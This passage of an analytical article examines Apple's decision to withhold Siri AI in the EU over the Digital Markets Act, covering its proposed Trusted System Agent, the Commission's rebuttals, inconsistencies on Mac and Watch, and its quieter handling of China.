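This access is broad but not unlimited. Users must be able to consent to each feature. Google may limit the five most sensitive features, including searching app data and operating apps, to companies that meet its privacy and security standards, and independent certifiers help check that they do. The Commission had published a draft for consultation in April, so Apple had some idea of its approach before making its statement in June.

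Consent and certification wouldn't stop prompt injection, so Apple is right that some danger would remain. But a malicious email could trick Siri AI too. Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, thinks Apple has made an exception to its strict security model "in order to stay relevant", according to a Verge article excerpted in *Apple blames DMA for delaying Siri AI in Europe*.

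#### Apple's proposal and the Commission's answer

Apple proposed a Trusted System Agent, a layer of software between other companies' assistants and the phone. An assistant would request the information it needed from this layer, such as one message about a flight, instead of reading the whole inbox. Apple wanted to release Siri AI in the EU straight away and introduce the layer over the following 18 months.

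The Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 9 June that the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops a company from introducing new products (AP, 2026). He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance on the iPhone, and compared this to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit. A week later, Wezembeek, a Commission official, said Apple had "effectively wanted a regulatory holiday" (MLex, 2026).

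The two sides disagreed about whether Apple had proposed anything. Apple complained that regulators had accepted none of its solutions, while the Commission told Neowin, in *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026), that Apple hadn't developed any that complied. Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, helps reconcile these accounts by reporting that Apple suggested the Trusted System Agent in November 2025 but had not built it and wanted approval before starting. A Commission official said Apple had never explained in detail how it would work.

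It is reasonable for Apple to want approval before spending money on a system that regulators might reject. Apple can also point out that Google has until August 2027 for most of its changes, and until August 2028 to let people use several assistants' wake words at once. Gemini keeps its advantages until then, so Google gets more than a year of the head start that Apple was refused. The Commission could answer that Google's features were already on people's phones and that Google now has a binding timetable, whereas Apple was asking to launch something new when it had only an idea to offer.

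#### The Mac and the Watch

Apple did release Siri AI on Macs in the EU. Pixel Envy found the security argument unconvincing as a result, since Macs are much more open than iPhones and people already run other companies' AI assistants on them.

Apple could legally add Siri AI to the Mac without opening anything to rivals, because the Commission has never named the Mac's software as one of the platforms these DMA duties cover. Apple has also long argued that phones need stricter protection. In 2021 Federighi testified in the Epic Games case that Apple found the level of malware, or harmful software, on the Mac unacceptable. He was defending Apple's control of the App Store, so that argument too served the company's commercial interests.

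Apple gave two different answers on the same day about whether Apple Watch users in the EU would get Siri AI. In its main press release, Apple promised that they would, and iClarified's *Apple Says DMA Will Delay Siri AI on iPhone and iPad* (2026) repeated the promise. But in its statement on the DMA, Apple ruled the Watch out, because Siri AI on a Watch needs a paired iPhone that also has Siri AI. Engadget updated *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (2026) on 9 June to reflect this, and Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) also included Watches in the delay. The Watch was therefore affected, even though the DMA dispute is formally about iPhones and iPads.

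#### Where the dispute stands

The tone improved over the summer. Cook spoke to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and a spokesperson called the conversation "constructive", according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*. When the Financial Times asked about Siri, a White House official referred to a 2025 memorandum on possible tariffs in response to foreign fines on American companies.

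By early October there was still no agreement. Van Genabith (2026) reported in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* that Mark Gurman of Bloomberg considered a further delay of about five months, to March 2027, the best case. Gurman suspected that Apple was also holding Siri AI back so that annoyed customers would put pressure on the Commission. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, which campaigns for online privacy, had called the delay "very much a lobbying tactic" in the Verge article.

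In September 2025 Apple asked the EU to repeal the Digital Markets Act or scale it back, and the Commission said it had no intention of doing so (Fortune, 2025). Apple has also delayed AI features in the EU before. The first version of Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after American ones (The Next Web, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026).

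That doesn't prove that the current delay is a tactic. Withholding Siri AI makes iPhones less attractive in one of Apple's largest markets, so it would be an expensive way to lobby. But if security were the only obstacle, Apple could have spent the months since November building the layer that it says would make access safe. Numerama reported in June that no Apple engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors. Apple's fears for its users are well founded, but it also has a strong interest in keeping Siri the only assistant with full use of the iPhone, and its conduct in Europe fits that interest at least as well as it fits those fears.

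### China

Apple withheld more from China and said much less about it. Siri AI and all the other new Apple Intelligence features are unavailable there, on Macs as well as iPhones, "while Apple works through regulatory requirements". Apple didn't name the requirements, accuse officials of refusing to engage, or mention users' privacy.

The main obstacle is probably China's August 2023 rules on generative AI. Companies that offer such AI to the public must register it with the authorities, pass a security assessment and keep its answers within the government's limits on speech. Regulators have approved many Chinese models, but no leading American one. Apple therefore turned to a local partner for its earlier AI features. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that iPhones in China would use his company's technology.

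Siri AI still hasn't launched in China, and Apple has given no date.

If Apple criticized every government that threatened its users' privacy, it would have at least as much to say about China as about Europe. Since 2018, a company owned by the government of Guizhou province has run iCloud for customers in mainland China, which Apple accepted to comply with Chinese law. European regulators, by contrast, want to let people choose which company's assistant reads their messages. Apple may simply have judged that public criticism could persuade European regulators but would only cause trouble with the Chinese government, whose goodwill it also needs to make most of its iPhones.
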